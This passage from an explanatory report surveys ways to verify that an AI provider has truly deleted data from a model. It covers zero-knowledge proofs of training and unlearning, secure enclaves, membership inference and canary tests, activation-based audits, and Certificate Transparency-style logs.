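The team built the protocol with Spartan, a proof system that needs no trusted party to set it up. For unlearning, they tried retraining, amnesiac unlearning, and the reverse training step that moves the toy model from 10 to 6. In amnesiac unlearning, the provider stores the change each record made to the weights and later subtracts it. This is only approximate, because a record's early effect on the weights also alters what the model learns from later records.

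The test model was a linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of its inputs. The team trained it on 100 made-up records of ten numbers each, going through the data three times, and then deleted ten records.

| | Retraining | Amnesiac unlearning | Reverse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving the training | 4 min 32 s | 4 min 32 s | 4 min 31 s |
| Checking that proof | 1 min 36 s | 1 min 37 s | 1 min 35 s |
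| Proving the unlearning | 4 min 58 s | 2 min 18 s | 53 s |
| Checking that proof | 1 min 48 s | 49 s | 20 s |

Creating or checking a proof of absence took less than a second. Amnesiac unlearning needs only a subtraction, but it took longer to prove than reverse training because the circuit has to check the stored changes against their hash, and hashing takes a lot of computation inside a proof. A provider that plans to prove its unlearning may therefore want a different method from a provider that only plans to run it.

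Three passes through 100 short records amount to 300 tiny updates, which a laptop could finish in well under a second. Checking the proof therefore takes much longer than repeating the training would, but the auditor doesn't have to see the data. Another variant of Spartan cut checking to under a second, after a one-time preparation of about eight minutes, but raised proving time to about 34 minutes.

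Proving time rose quickly with the size of the model. It took 5 minutes 8 seconds to prove the training of a logistic regression model, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and 9 minutes 50 seconds for a neural network with two hidden neurons. A network with four hidden neurons, about 50 weights, took 24 minutes 16 seconds to prove and 6 minutes 42 seconds to check. On real datasets, proving time for linear regression grew roughly in proportion to the amount of data, from 2 minutes 22 seconds for 600 numbers to 13 minutes 36 seconds for 3,324.

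These experiments show that the protocol works for different unlearning methods, but the models tested are many orders of magnitude smaller than the ones people usually worry about.

### What the proofs leave out

The protocol stops a provider from adding (user 5, 30) back, but not from adding (user 7, 30). A provider that invents user 7 can restore the same number, raise the mean again, and prove every step. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat this as out of scope. They suggest that a provider could record all added data in a public log, so that others could compare new records with deleted ones. Such a log could reveal exact copies, but not which of those copies came from honest users.

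The provider may also keep the old model and go on using it. No proof about a new model can show that the provider erased every copy of the old one. To rule out continued use, the provider would have to prove that its answers come from the committed model. This used to be very slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review with its own measurements, cites a system that needs almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed one text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). But it also lists a newer system, from Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second with the 31-billion-weight model Gemma 4 on a single chip. Proving which model gave an answer may soon be practical, at least for a sample of answers.

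User 5 is safe only as long as somebody verifies every later update, and few people who have asked a company to delete their data will want to check its proofs for years afterwards. Eisenhofer and colleagues say it is enough if a majority of honest users check the proofs, or an auditor whom users trust. They also note that users would need a way to report invalid proofs and have the provider penalised.

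### Secure hardware as a cheaper route

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor. It runs a program in isolation, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change what happens inside. The hardware can then sign a statement that a particular program ran and produced a particular output.

Eisenhofer and colleagues explain that an enclave could replace the SNARK in their protocol. The enclave would run the same checks on the same hashes and sign the result, and the rest of the protocol would not change. They describe a system by Weng and colleagues that already does unlearning in Intel's enclaves by retraining only the sub-model trained on the deleted record.

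Using an enclave takes far less computation than producing a cryptographic proof, because the processor runs the procedure without having to turn it into equations. But Xia and colleagues point out that users must trust both the hardware vendor and the people who wrote the enclave's software. Eisenhofer and colleagues add that the vendor has to remain available to sign results, and that enclaves may have too little memory or not work well with the graphics processors used for machine learning. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the isolation of such hardware, for example by inferring secrets from timing or patterns of memory use.

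Many requesters could still be better off trusting the chip manufacturer than the provider. They have a reason to distrust the provider, because it would save money by skipping the unlearning, while a chip manufacturer has no obvious interest in whether one company deletes one person's data. But the provider usually has physical control of the machine, and if it extracted the signing key, it could sign any statement. An enclave also does nothing about the invented user 7 or old copies of the model.

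### The cost of proving larger training runs

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended proofs of training well beyond toy models. Its system, Kaizen, proves the training of a 10-million-weight version of VGG-11, an image classifier. Kaizen combines the proofs of all the training steps into a single 1.36-megabyte proof, which an auditor can check in about a tenth of a second however long the training was.

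Producing the proof is the hard part. An early version of Kaizen needed 22 minutes for each training step, in which the model learns from 16 images. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the later figure at about 15 minutes. At that speed, a short training run of 10,000 steps, or about three passes through a dataset of 50,000 images, would take about 104 days if the provider proved the steps one after another.

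Xia and colleagues explain why proving takes so much more computation than training. AI processors are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic on 8- or 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems need exact arithmetic on numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one training step of a language model with 7 billion weights, storing and working on these values takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the program has to process the model one layer at a time.

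The provers that Xia and colleagues measured begin by converting the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers. The result can differ slightly from a model trained with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so a provider that trains in the usual way would have to put the converted model into service for the proof to apply to the model people use.

Progress since Kaizen has come mainly from proving less. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves fine-tuning with LoRA, which changes only a small set of extra weights. For language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step on a single text took 122 to 249 seconds, and computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about 1,000 times that of the training step.

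*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a faster system that also suits deletion better. The provider commits to a dataset and to a policy specifying which records it may use. If it trains on a record the policy does not allow, or skips a step, it cannot produce a valid proof. If the policy excluded all deleted records, a proof of retraining would also prove exact unlearning for the extra weights. According to Xia and colleagues, this system proves a step in 17 to 31 seconds on two to four large graphics processors.

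The last column of this table shows the time for one step multiplied by 10,000. The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so the comparison is rough.

| System | What one step trains | Time to prove one step | Time for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | All 10 million weights of an image classifier, on 16 images | 15 minutes | 104 days |
| Liao and colleagues | Extra weights for a language model of 3 to 13 billion weights, on one text | 2 to 4 minutes, or 5 to 13 with commitments | 14 to 29 days, or 32 to 93 with commitments |
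| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Extra weights for a language model, on texts of 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds | 2 to 4 days |

Checking may also take longer than it first appears. Liao and colleagues report that it takes less than four seconds per step. When Xia and colleagues ran the system themselves, checking took 14% to 31% as long as proving. An auditor who had to check thousands of separate steps would need a lot of computing time, unless the provider combined the proofs as Kaizen does.

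### Proving an approximate method

The provider can avoid proving another training run if its unlearning method involves no training. Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) designed such a method for this reason in *ZK-APEX*. In their setting, a company has sent a model to people's phones, and each phone has adapted its copy to its owner's data. The company wants every copy to forget certain training examples. Each phone, rather than the company, must prove that this was done, without revealing its owner's version of the model.

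The company works out which weights matter most for the examples to be forgotten, and publishes a list of those weights. In the main experiment, the list covered 4% of the weights in some of the model's layers. The phone sets those weights to zero, then adjusts the others so that the model still works well for the phone's owner. The best adjustment is the solution to a set of linear equations. The proof takes little computation because the circuit only has to check the solution, not find it, just as checking that $x = 3$ solves $2x + 1 = 7$ is easier than solving the equation.

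Maheri and colleagues tested this on an image classifier that had to forget 33,600 training images. Accuracy on the kind of images to be forgotten fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, close to the 50.1% of a retrained model. Accuracy on the owner's images hardly changed, from 81.0% to 80.9%. The proof took about two hours to produce and ten minutes to check, and was about 400 megabytes. The team extrapolated from small pieces of the calculation to estimate that proving full retraining would take 25 million hours, or more than 2,800 years. Even a single pass of reverse training would take 4.9 million hours.

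The two hours do not cover everything that Eisenhofer and colleagues require. Maheri and colleagues assume that the phone has already made a valid commitment to its starting model, for example with a proof of training, which would take the most computation. The circuit also doesn't check the matrix that the phone computes from its owner's data and uses to work out the adjustment. Someone who tampered with the phone could substitute a different matrix and so gain some control over the final weights.

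A company asked to delete someone's data would have to prove that it had used that data to choose the right weights to set to zero. ZK-APEX does not prove this step. Maheri and colleagues also say that their proof covers the procedure and that forgetting "is not a cryptographic guarantee". They rely on tests of the model to assess forgetting.

### What a large language model would need

If proving a training run takes 1,000 times as long as the training itself, proving the whole of a two-month language model run would take the same machines about 167 years. The true figure could be higher because the ratio comes from LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed, so the provider can commit to them once and reuse that commitment at every step. In full training, all the weights change at every step. Liang and colleagues call proving every step at this scale impractical with current techniques,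 and their own system proves results of the finished model instead.

Checking a random sample of steps would take much less computation than checking them all. Liao and colleagues describe an earlier system, VeriML, in which the provider commits to the model at intermediate points and later proves only the steps that the auditor picks. This works well against a provider that skips work throughout training, but badly for deletion, because one person's record may affect only a few steps. If a provider secretly used a deleted record in three steps out of 10,000, an auditor who picked 300 steps at random would have only about a 9% chance of checking any of those three.

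A more promising option is to decide in advance where personal data may go. A company could train its main model without users' chats and use the chats only to train a small set of extra weights. When a user deleted a chat, the company would retrain only the extra weights and prove that it had left the chat out. At the speeds *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take days, and the company could handle many deletion requests in one run. This would not help people whose details are already in the main model, such as those whose data the company collected from the public web.

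## The view that the model itself must be tested

People whose details reached a model from the public web cannot expect a proof of unlearning soon, but an auditor can still test the model. Gulati and Wunder want auditors to rely on such tests. The argument is that someone who asks a company to forget a chat cares about what the model retains, so good paperwork does not satisfy the request if the model still retains the chat.

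A test can also reveal problems that proofs miss, such as an unlearning function that does nothing or a record the provider has added back under an invented user's name.

### Membership inference

The most common test is membership inference, which Li and colleagues ran on their film-rating models. It relies on the loss, a measure of the model's error on a record, which is usually a little lower for training data than for other data.

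How low the loss must be to count as evidence depends on the record. Any language model predicts a birthday greeting well and a list of random digits badly, whether or not either was in its training data. Stronger tests therefore use reference models, which the auditor trains on similar data, some with the record and some without it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced one called LiRA, short for likelihood ratio attack. It compares how probable the observed loss $\ell$ would be in each group:

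$$\frac{\Pr(\ell \mid \text{trained with the record})}{\Pr(\ell \mid \text{trained without it})}$$

A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data.

Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers were judging these tests badly, because a test's average accuracy doesn't show whether it can confidently identify anybody's record. They recommended measuring the share of training records that a test flags (the true positive rate) when it wrongly flags only a very small share of other records (the false positive rate).

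Suppose the test has a false positive rate of 1%. If a million people run it on the model of a provider that did remove their data, about 10,000 of them will get false alarms.

### How well it works on language models

Large language models are hard to test in this way because each text is usually used only once or a few times in training, among billions of others. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out whether stronger tests would help. LiRA beat guessing, but on models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, its score stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for one with about a billion. When the team trained a smaller model with two passes through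 half the data, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

*CheckMIABench* (2026) evaluated several weaker tests on the Pythia family of open models, using training and non-training texts from the same source. No test scored significantly above 0.5, which is chance level, on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

In the most informative experiment, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026) re-ran the 50-billion-token middle stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents of similar type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. The institute's own run had used the same data in the same order, apart from the added documents. It therefore gave the testers an almost perfect reference for what the model would have been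 like without those documents, which a real auditor would not have.

For documents the model had seen once, the test scored 0.767 with this reference. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 3.8% of them, while tests without a reference model detected at most 1.6%. One exposure raised the model's probability for each token by about 2% on average, but the increase varied so much between documents that most exposed documents did not stand out.

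If a million people asked for deletion and the provider ignored 2,000 of them, the test would correctly flag 76 of the 2,000 and wrongly flag 9,980 of the others. Only about 0.8% of the flagged requesters would have a genuine complaint. Banaei and colleagues give the same figure for a pool in which 0.2% of documents were in the training data.

For a single requester who thinks it equally likely that the provider did or did not remove the record, a positive result would raise the chance that the record is still there from 50% to 79%. A negative result, which most people who ask for deletion hope for, would lower it only to 49%, because the test misses nearly all the records that are still there.

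The test works better in some circumstances. Setting a separate cutoff for each type of document raised the overall share caught to 16.5%, and the share for short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange to 52%. Allowing for the noise in each document's score as well raised the overall share to 31.4%. Among scientific papers, the test caught 6% of those inserted once, 41% inserted four times and 79% inserted eight times, although there were only about 100 pairs at each level.

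Pooling evidence helped most. With 13 matched pairs of documents, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a false positive rate of 5%. Someone with hundreds of deleted chats therefore has a much better chance of detecting their use than someone with one. But the method needs a close reference model and similar documents that the provider never used. The team needed 87 pairs when the only reference was the published model from before this stage of training.

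Deleted chats may also be easier to detect if the provider used them for fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning uses much less data and often goes through it several times, so the model memorises more of each record.

### The missing reference model

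In the toy case, the auditor sees a model that gives 10 and wants to know whether 30 was in the data. The mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 is 10, but so is the mean of 4, 8, 12 and 16. The auditor would have to know the other numbers to say how surprising 10 would be if 30 was not in the data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, make this objection in general form. Let $x$ be the record, $D$ the training data, $f$ the model and $T$ the test result, and let $S$ be the set of results that would count as evidence of use. The false positive rate is

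$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\big[T(f,x) \in S\big]$$

The probability is defined over models trained on the same data without the record, so somebody has to train such models to measure it. An outsider does not know the rest of the data, and training even one more large model is extremely expensive.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from texts the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. But later articles mention later events, so the test may be detecting when an article was written. Authors could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object to this with an example in which J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have picked Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web without the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability,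 because its training data included reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles.

In the OLMo experiment, papers from the arXiv preprint server that Banaei and colleagues never inserted still became more predictable, by 0.0421 on their scale, because the model had seen other arXiv papers. The effect of inserting a paper was smaller, at 0.0232. A careless auditor could therefore accuse a provider of using a paper when it had only used similar ones.

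Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine an auditor who presents a membership inference test to a judge. They found that these tests often flag records that merely resemble a training record, so the company could discredit the auditor by running the test on some of those. The problem is worse for text, because people constantly repeat and paraphrase one another. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) therefore calls exact membership "a blurred target". If a model can output a requester's address, the requester may not care which record it came from, but the distinction matters a great deal to a provider accused of ignoring a deletion request.

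The objection is weaker if the provider cooperates, since the provider has the data. One model retrained without any of the deleted records could serve as the reference for all of them. Its training would not have to match the original run exactly. In the OLMo experiment, a reference trained on the same data in a different order kept 92% of the near-perfect reference's advantage over guessing. However, a model retrained without the deleted records is also what exact unlearning produces, so a provider that had one could put it into service. A retrained model is therefore most useful in a trial. The provider retrains once, checks that a quicker unlearning method and the auditor's test both give sensible results when compared with the retrained model, and uses the quicker method from then on.

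### Markers planted before training

People who plan ahead can avoid the need for a reference model. Zhang and colleagues recommend canaries, which are random strings added to a text before anybody collects it. A news site might give every article a random nine-digit number. To test a model later, the site measures the model's loss on the real number and on many alternatives, and ranks them. If the model never saw the real number, no rank is more likely than another. The chance that the real number is among the top $k$ of $|\mathcal{X}|$ candidates is then

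$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

Among 1,000 candidates, the real number has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first by luck, provided that the site chose it at random and nobody copied it into other texts. Establishing this doesn't require retraining any model.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. The first is the statistical trace left in a model trained on watermarked text, in which the author has slightly favoured certain words according to a secret key. The second is a model reciting several sentences of unpredictable text in response to a short prompt, which could not plausibly happen by chance.

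In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020), Sommer, Song and colleagues designed markers specifically for checking deletion. Before uploading their images, a user adds a small private pattern to some of them and gives those images a wrong label they choose. A model trained on these images learns to link the pattern with the label. After asking for deletion, the user sends the model new images with the pattern and counts how often it gives that label.

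If there are ten labels and the provider has deleted the data, the model should give the chosen label for about 3 of 30 marked images. Assuming a one in ten chance for each image, a user who complained only at 10 or more would wrongly accuse an honest provider about once in 2,200 audits. If the model still links the pattern with the label, the count will usually be much higher. In experiments on four sets of images and one of news texts, Sommer and colleagues got the rates of false accusations and missed failures to delete below one in 1,000 with 30 queries, when 5% of users took part and each marked half of their data. A standard defence against hidden patterns weakened the signal, but the test remained useful.

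Markers usually give better evidence of unlearning than membership inference does, because a user can first confirm that the marker is detectable. *SMS* (2025), which proposes another marking method, requires a verification method to detect the data before unlearning and to stop detecting it afterwards. An ordinary membership inference test that finds nothing after unlearning may never have been able to detect the record.

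But few people mark their data before a company collects it, and they can't mark it afterwards. They also need enough data for the model to learn the pattern, and the provider must not be able to tell who is sending the queries. Other users may object to hidden patterns that make the model give wrong answers. A marker can also disappear while the rest of the record's influence remains. *SMS* says that existing marker methods don't work for genuine, unmarked records or for approximate unlearning, which is the kind that most needs checking.

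### Tests of what happens inside a language model

A model can stop giving an answer and still hold the information needed to produce it. Several recent tests therefore examine the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy activity from one model into another. They begin with the original model, which knows the facts to be forgotten. At one layer, they replace its activity with that of a model retrained without those facts, and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting the right answer. They then do the same with activity from the unlearned model. The erasure at that layer is

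$$\frac{\text{damage done by the unlearned model's activity}}{\text{damage done by the retrained model's activity}}$$

with values limited to between 0 and 1. If the retrained model's activity lowers the answer's score by 2 and the unlearned model's lowers it by 0.5, the result is 0.25, so most of the knowledge is still there. The overall score averages the layers, with more weight on those that hold more of the knowledge.

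Lee and colleagues tried the test on 30 small language models trained on facts about invented authors and 30 trained without them. The test separated the two groups with a score of 0.971, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 for four standard membership inference tests. Those four tests did much better on these models than on OLMo, probably because these models had learned the facts in fine-tuning.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, translate the activity in a model's middle layers into words. They ask about a forgotten author without giving the name, then check whether the name is among the ten words the activity points to most strongly, even if the model does not say it. On their scale, a retrained model scores 0 and the original model scores 1. Of 398 publicly available unlearned models, 85% scored above 0, and the median was 0.69. Many of these models had passed the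 usual tests of their answers.

Higher scores also correlated with faster recovery of the lost knowledge in later training, though they did not predict which facts would return. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) likewise finds that models with more residual knowledge were easier to attack after unlearning, and suggests using residual knowledge as a warning sign.

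The most important result for auditors comes from Song and colleagues, who trained models to score low on a test they had designed. The scores fell, but the models recovered more of the forgotten knowledge afterwards, because the training had hidden it from the test instead of removing it. If a provider trains a model against an auditor's test, even with good intentions, the test becomes worthless as evidence, so auditors should withhold some tests from providers.

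Both methods need a retrained model for comparison, so they have the same practical problem as membership inference. They are better suited to research on unlearning methods than to a complaint about one company's model.

### Comparing the model before and after

The auditor does not need a retrained model if the provider hands over the models from before and after unlearning. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TruVRF*, designed a test for a data broker whose contracts entitle it to both. The broker trains each model a little further on chosen data and measures how strongly the data pulls on the weights. In the toy case, the pull of 30 is its distance from the mean, so the pull rises from 20 to 25 when the model moves from 10 to 5. An increase in the pull suggests that the model has lost the data.

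TruVRF considers providers that ignore a deletion request, carry out only part of it, or remove other records instead. On image datasets, it was more than 90% accurate on average at identifying which class of images a provider had removed and at telling whether specific images were gone. Its estimates of how many images a provider had removed were off by 4.8% to 8.2%. It requires the model's full weights, which many companies would refuse to share.

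Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), from Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, needs less access. The auditor runs both models in a special environment that shows their internal activity but not their weights or training logs. The auditor also needs the records to be forgotten, a similar set of records that the provider kept, and a further set for comparison. For each record, RUV takes four measures of what changed between the two models:

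- whether different units inside the model respond to the record,
- how far the model's internal description of the record has moved,
- whether the records closest to it are still the same ones, and
- whether it now fits less well among similar records.

Any update to a model can change these measures, so RUV compares the forgotten records with the kept ones. It then shuffles records between the two groups many times to see how large a difference chance could produce. It accepts the unlearning only if at least two of the four measures changed more for the forgotten records than chance would explain.

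Zhou, Zhu and Liu tested RUV on image classifiers, using two exact and four approximate unlearning methods. RUV accepted genuine unlearning in 98.9% of cases on average when the request covered a whole class, such as every picture of one person, and in 94.9% when it covered selected samples. They also found that a provider that had done no internal unlearning could pass tests of outputs alone about 97% of the time, but RUV rejected more than 99% of the same submissions.

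These are good results, but the sample requests covered 10% of the samples, far more than one person's share of a large dataset. RUV also accepted the result in 84% of class requests and 65% of sample requests when the provider had removed only three-quarters of the requested data. The experiments did not include language models, and Zhou, Zhu and Liu name generative models as future work.

Both tests also assume that the auditor receives the real models. A provider could unlearn properly, submit the new model for testing, and keep the old one in service. Zhou, Zhu and Liu say that checking which model the public uses is outside the scope of RUV.

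### Proving the score of a committed model

Liang and colleagues use cryptography to stop the provider from switching models during a test, without showing the auditor the weights. Their system, zkLLMPoT, works in this order:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's loss on a piece of text, and the range of acceptable results.
2. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
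3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the provider.
4. The provider runs the committed model on the texts and proves the score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is in the range.

Because the commitment comes before the texts, the provider cannot adjust the model to do well on them. The proof covers one run of the finished model, so the time it takes does not depend on how long the training was. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for the operations covered, and checking took less than half a second. At 13 billion weights, proving took 131 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated these figures by timing the main operations separately on made-up inputs and adding up the times, some of which they estimated from measurements at other sizes. Committing to the weights of the smaller models took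 another 138 to 206 seconds, but a provider does this only once per model.

A zkLLMPoT membership check gives only the model's loss on one text. Suppose the provider proves that the loss on a deleted chat is 3.10 per token. If one exposure had the same effect as in the OLMo experiment, the loss would have been about 3.12 had the model never seen the chat. But the auditor cannot know that 3.12 is the right comparison. Loss also depends on how unusual the text is, so an unusual chat that the provider used can have a higher loss than an ordinary chat it did not use. The proof verifies the loss, but it does not show whether the provider used the chat.

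The system can also compare the committed model with a committed reference model. This comparison would be conclusive only if the provider proved that it trained the reference without the chat, which brings back the burden of producing proofs of training. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance. The auditor also sends the test texts to the provider in readable form, so checking a deleted chat means giving it back to the company that was supposed to delete it.

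### What a test result can settle

Tests are much better at refuting a claim of unlearning than at establishing one. If a model reproduces a long passage that existed only in a deleted chat, or still responds to a private marker, the requester has strong evidence that the data's influence remains, even if the ledger is intact and every proof is valid.

The value of a clean result depends on how likely the test is to detect data that is still in the model. A membership inference test that detects 3.8% of records would give a clean result for most people whose deletion requests the provider had ignored. The disappearance of a marker that was detectable before deletion is stronger evidence, but mainly about the marker itself. An auditor's report should therefore state how often the test detects data known to be in a comparable model, as well as its false positive rate.

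Different tests can also disagree. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another, and warn that providers may publish only the favourable results. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a membership test could detect a text and how easily they could extract it from the model. A model that passes a membership test might therefore still output a phone number from the deleted data. The auditor should choose the tests, use several kinds, and require the provider to commit to the model first.

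A model trained on a record can be identical to one trained without it, so no test of the model can establish that the provider never used the record or that the provider ran a particular procedure. Tests of the model also cannot show that the provider erased its stored copies or that it is not running an older model elsewhere.

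## Where the comparison with certificate logs holds and where it fails

Keeping a public log is much less demanding for a provider than proving its computations or opening its models to testing. One well-known success is Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that identify websites. Birkholz and colleagues describe SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), their standard for logging signed statements, as a generalisation of it. If public logs can expose false certificates, they might also expose false claims of deletion.

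When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends a certificate stating that a cryptographic key belongs to that web address. A certificate authority, an organisation the browser trusts, has signed it. Browsers trust many authorities, and any one of them can issue a certificate for any address. In 2011 somebody hacked the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), that attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system in which several organisations run public logs of certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with evidence that at least two logs have accepted it.

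### Merkle trees and their proofs

A plain hash chain would be a clumsy way to store millions of certificates. To show that the first entry in a chain of a million belongs there, the operator would have to supply a hash for every later entry, about 32 megabytes in all. Certificate logs use a Merkle tree instead, which combines hashes in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a 2021 specification, work through a tree with seven entries. The log's software hashes each entry, giving $h_1$ to $h_7$, then hashes neighbouring results together until only one is left:

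$$h_{12}=H(h_1\|h_2),\quad h_{34}=H(h_3\|h_4),\quad h_{56}=H(h_5\|h_6)$$

$$h_{1234}=H(h_{12}\|h_{34}),\quad h_{567}=H(h_{56}\|h_7),\quad \text{root}=H(h_{1234}\|h_{567})$$

The subscripts show which entries each hash covers. The root covers all seven, so a change to any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root and publishes it. (The full formula also puts a different marker in front of entries and pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.)

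An inclusion proof for entry 4 consists of $h_3$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{567}$. The auditor uses it as follows:

1. Hash entry 4 to get $h_4$.
2. Hash $h_3$ and $h_4$ together to get $h_{34}$.
3. Hash $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$ together to get $h_{1234}$.
4. Hash $h_{1234}$ and $h_{567}$ together, and compare the result with the published root.

An operator who had left entry 4 out of the tree could pass this check only by finding two inputs with the same hash. The proof is short because each additional hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree of 8 entries needs 3 hashes, and 20 hashes are enough for $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576 entries. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so an inclusion proof for a log of about a million entries is 640 bytes.

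A consistency proof compares two roots. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had three entries, $H(h_{12}\|h_3)$. The operator now sends $h_{12}$, $h_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{567}$. The auditor recomputes the old root from $h_{12}$ and $h_3$, then computes the new root from all four hashes. If both are right, the first three entries are the same in both versions. If the operator had since rewritten entry 2, $h_{12}$ would have changed, and no single value of it would produce both roots. For a million entries, this proof needs at most 21 hashes.

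### Split views and witnesses

Inclusion and consistency proofs each relate to a particular root, so a dishonest operator can present a split view by giving different roots to different people. A requester and a regulator who received different roots could each check both kinds of proof for years without finding anything wrong. They would discover the split view only by comparing roots, a practice known as gossip. Laurie and colleagues do not define a method for this, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

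Some newer logs rely on witnesses, independent parties who sign the log's root. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the last one it signed. Suppose there are 15 witnesses, and auditors accept a root only if 10 have signed it. Two conflicting versions would need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness would not do that, because neither version is a longer copy of the other, so the operator would need the help of at least five dishonest ones. Transparency.dev reports that 15 witness devices are in use with custodians around the world. However, the whole network depends on one team's reputation, so the devices are less independent than 15 unrelated witnesses would be.

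Merkle trees and witnesses are already used in several kinds of log, and they would work as well for deletion requests as for certificates because a witness doesn't need to understand a log's entries. But this also means that a witness's signature is no evidence that an entry is true, so somebody else has to check that.

### Why logging works for certificates

In *Claimant Model*, a guide that accompanies Google's log software Trillian, a certificate authority makes a claim, a browser relies on it, and a third party must be able to check it. The claim must also be falsifiable, meaning that someone can show it is false if it is. With certificates, only the domain owner can do this, because only the owner knows which certificates they authorised. If the owner finds a certificate they did not authorise, the browser's maker can stop trusting the authority that issued it.

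To catch false certificates, a domain owner has to see every certificate for the domain that browsers might accept. Each log entry contains the substance of the certificate, so anyone who reads the entry sees what the authority certified. Browsers can also refuse certificates that have not been logged. To use a false certificate against those browsers, an attacker has to log it, which gives the owner a chance to notice.

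The present system leaves a short gap in which a browser can accept a certificate that is not yet in the log. Filippo Valsorda, an engineer who works on such logs, points out that browsers check a log's signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set period, rather than an inclusion proof. Laurie and colleagues calculate that an attacker could use a false certificate for up to twice that period before anyone could find it in the log. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda, 2026) describes a new format that closes the gap by building the logging into the certificate. An authority cannot issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree, according to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026). Google has been testing the format in Chrome and plans to begin setting up the public system in early 2027.

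Logging can still fail if nobody reads the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued, without Cloudflare's authorisation, twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up website addresses. The certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs its own logs and sells customers a service that watches for false certificates, but its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it learned of these twelve only when outsiders reported them in September 2025.

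Cloudflare also considers the discovery lucky. Unlike browsers, most programs that use its lookup service don't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have kept these certificates out of the logs. Fina said that it had issued them for internal testing and had destroyed the matching private keys. Cloudflare had no way to verify that the keys were gone. Although the logs had worked as intended, they could not be used to check a claim of deletion.

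### What carries over to deletion requests

The comparison holds well for the deletion request. A request is a message, so a ledger can record it or its hash directly, and the requester knows whether they sent it. If the provider leaves it out, gives it the wrong date or adds a withdrawal that never happened, the requester can spot the error just as a domain owner can spot a false certificate. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) describes a similar check for messaging services, which log their users' public keys so that users can look for keys they never added to their accounts.

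An entry that reads "unlearning completed" differs because it describes a model held elsewhere. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering such a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". The issuer can later register a correction, but the standard does not require anyone to look for errors.

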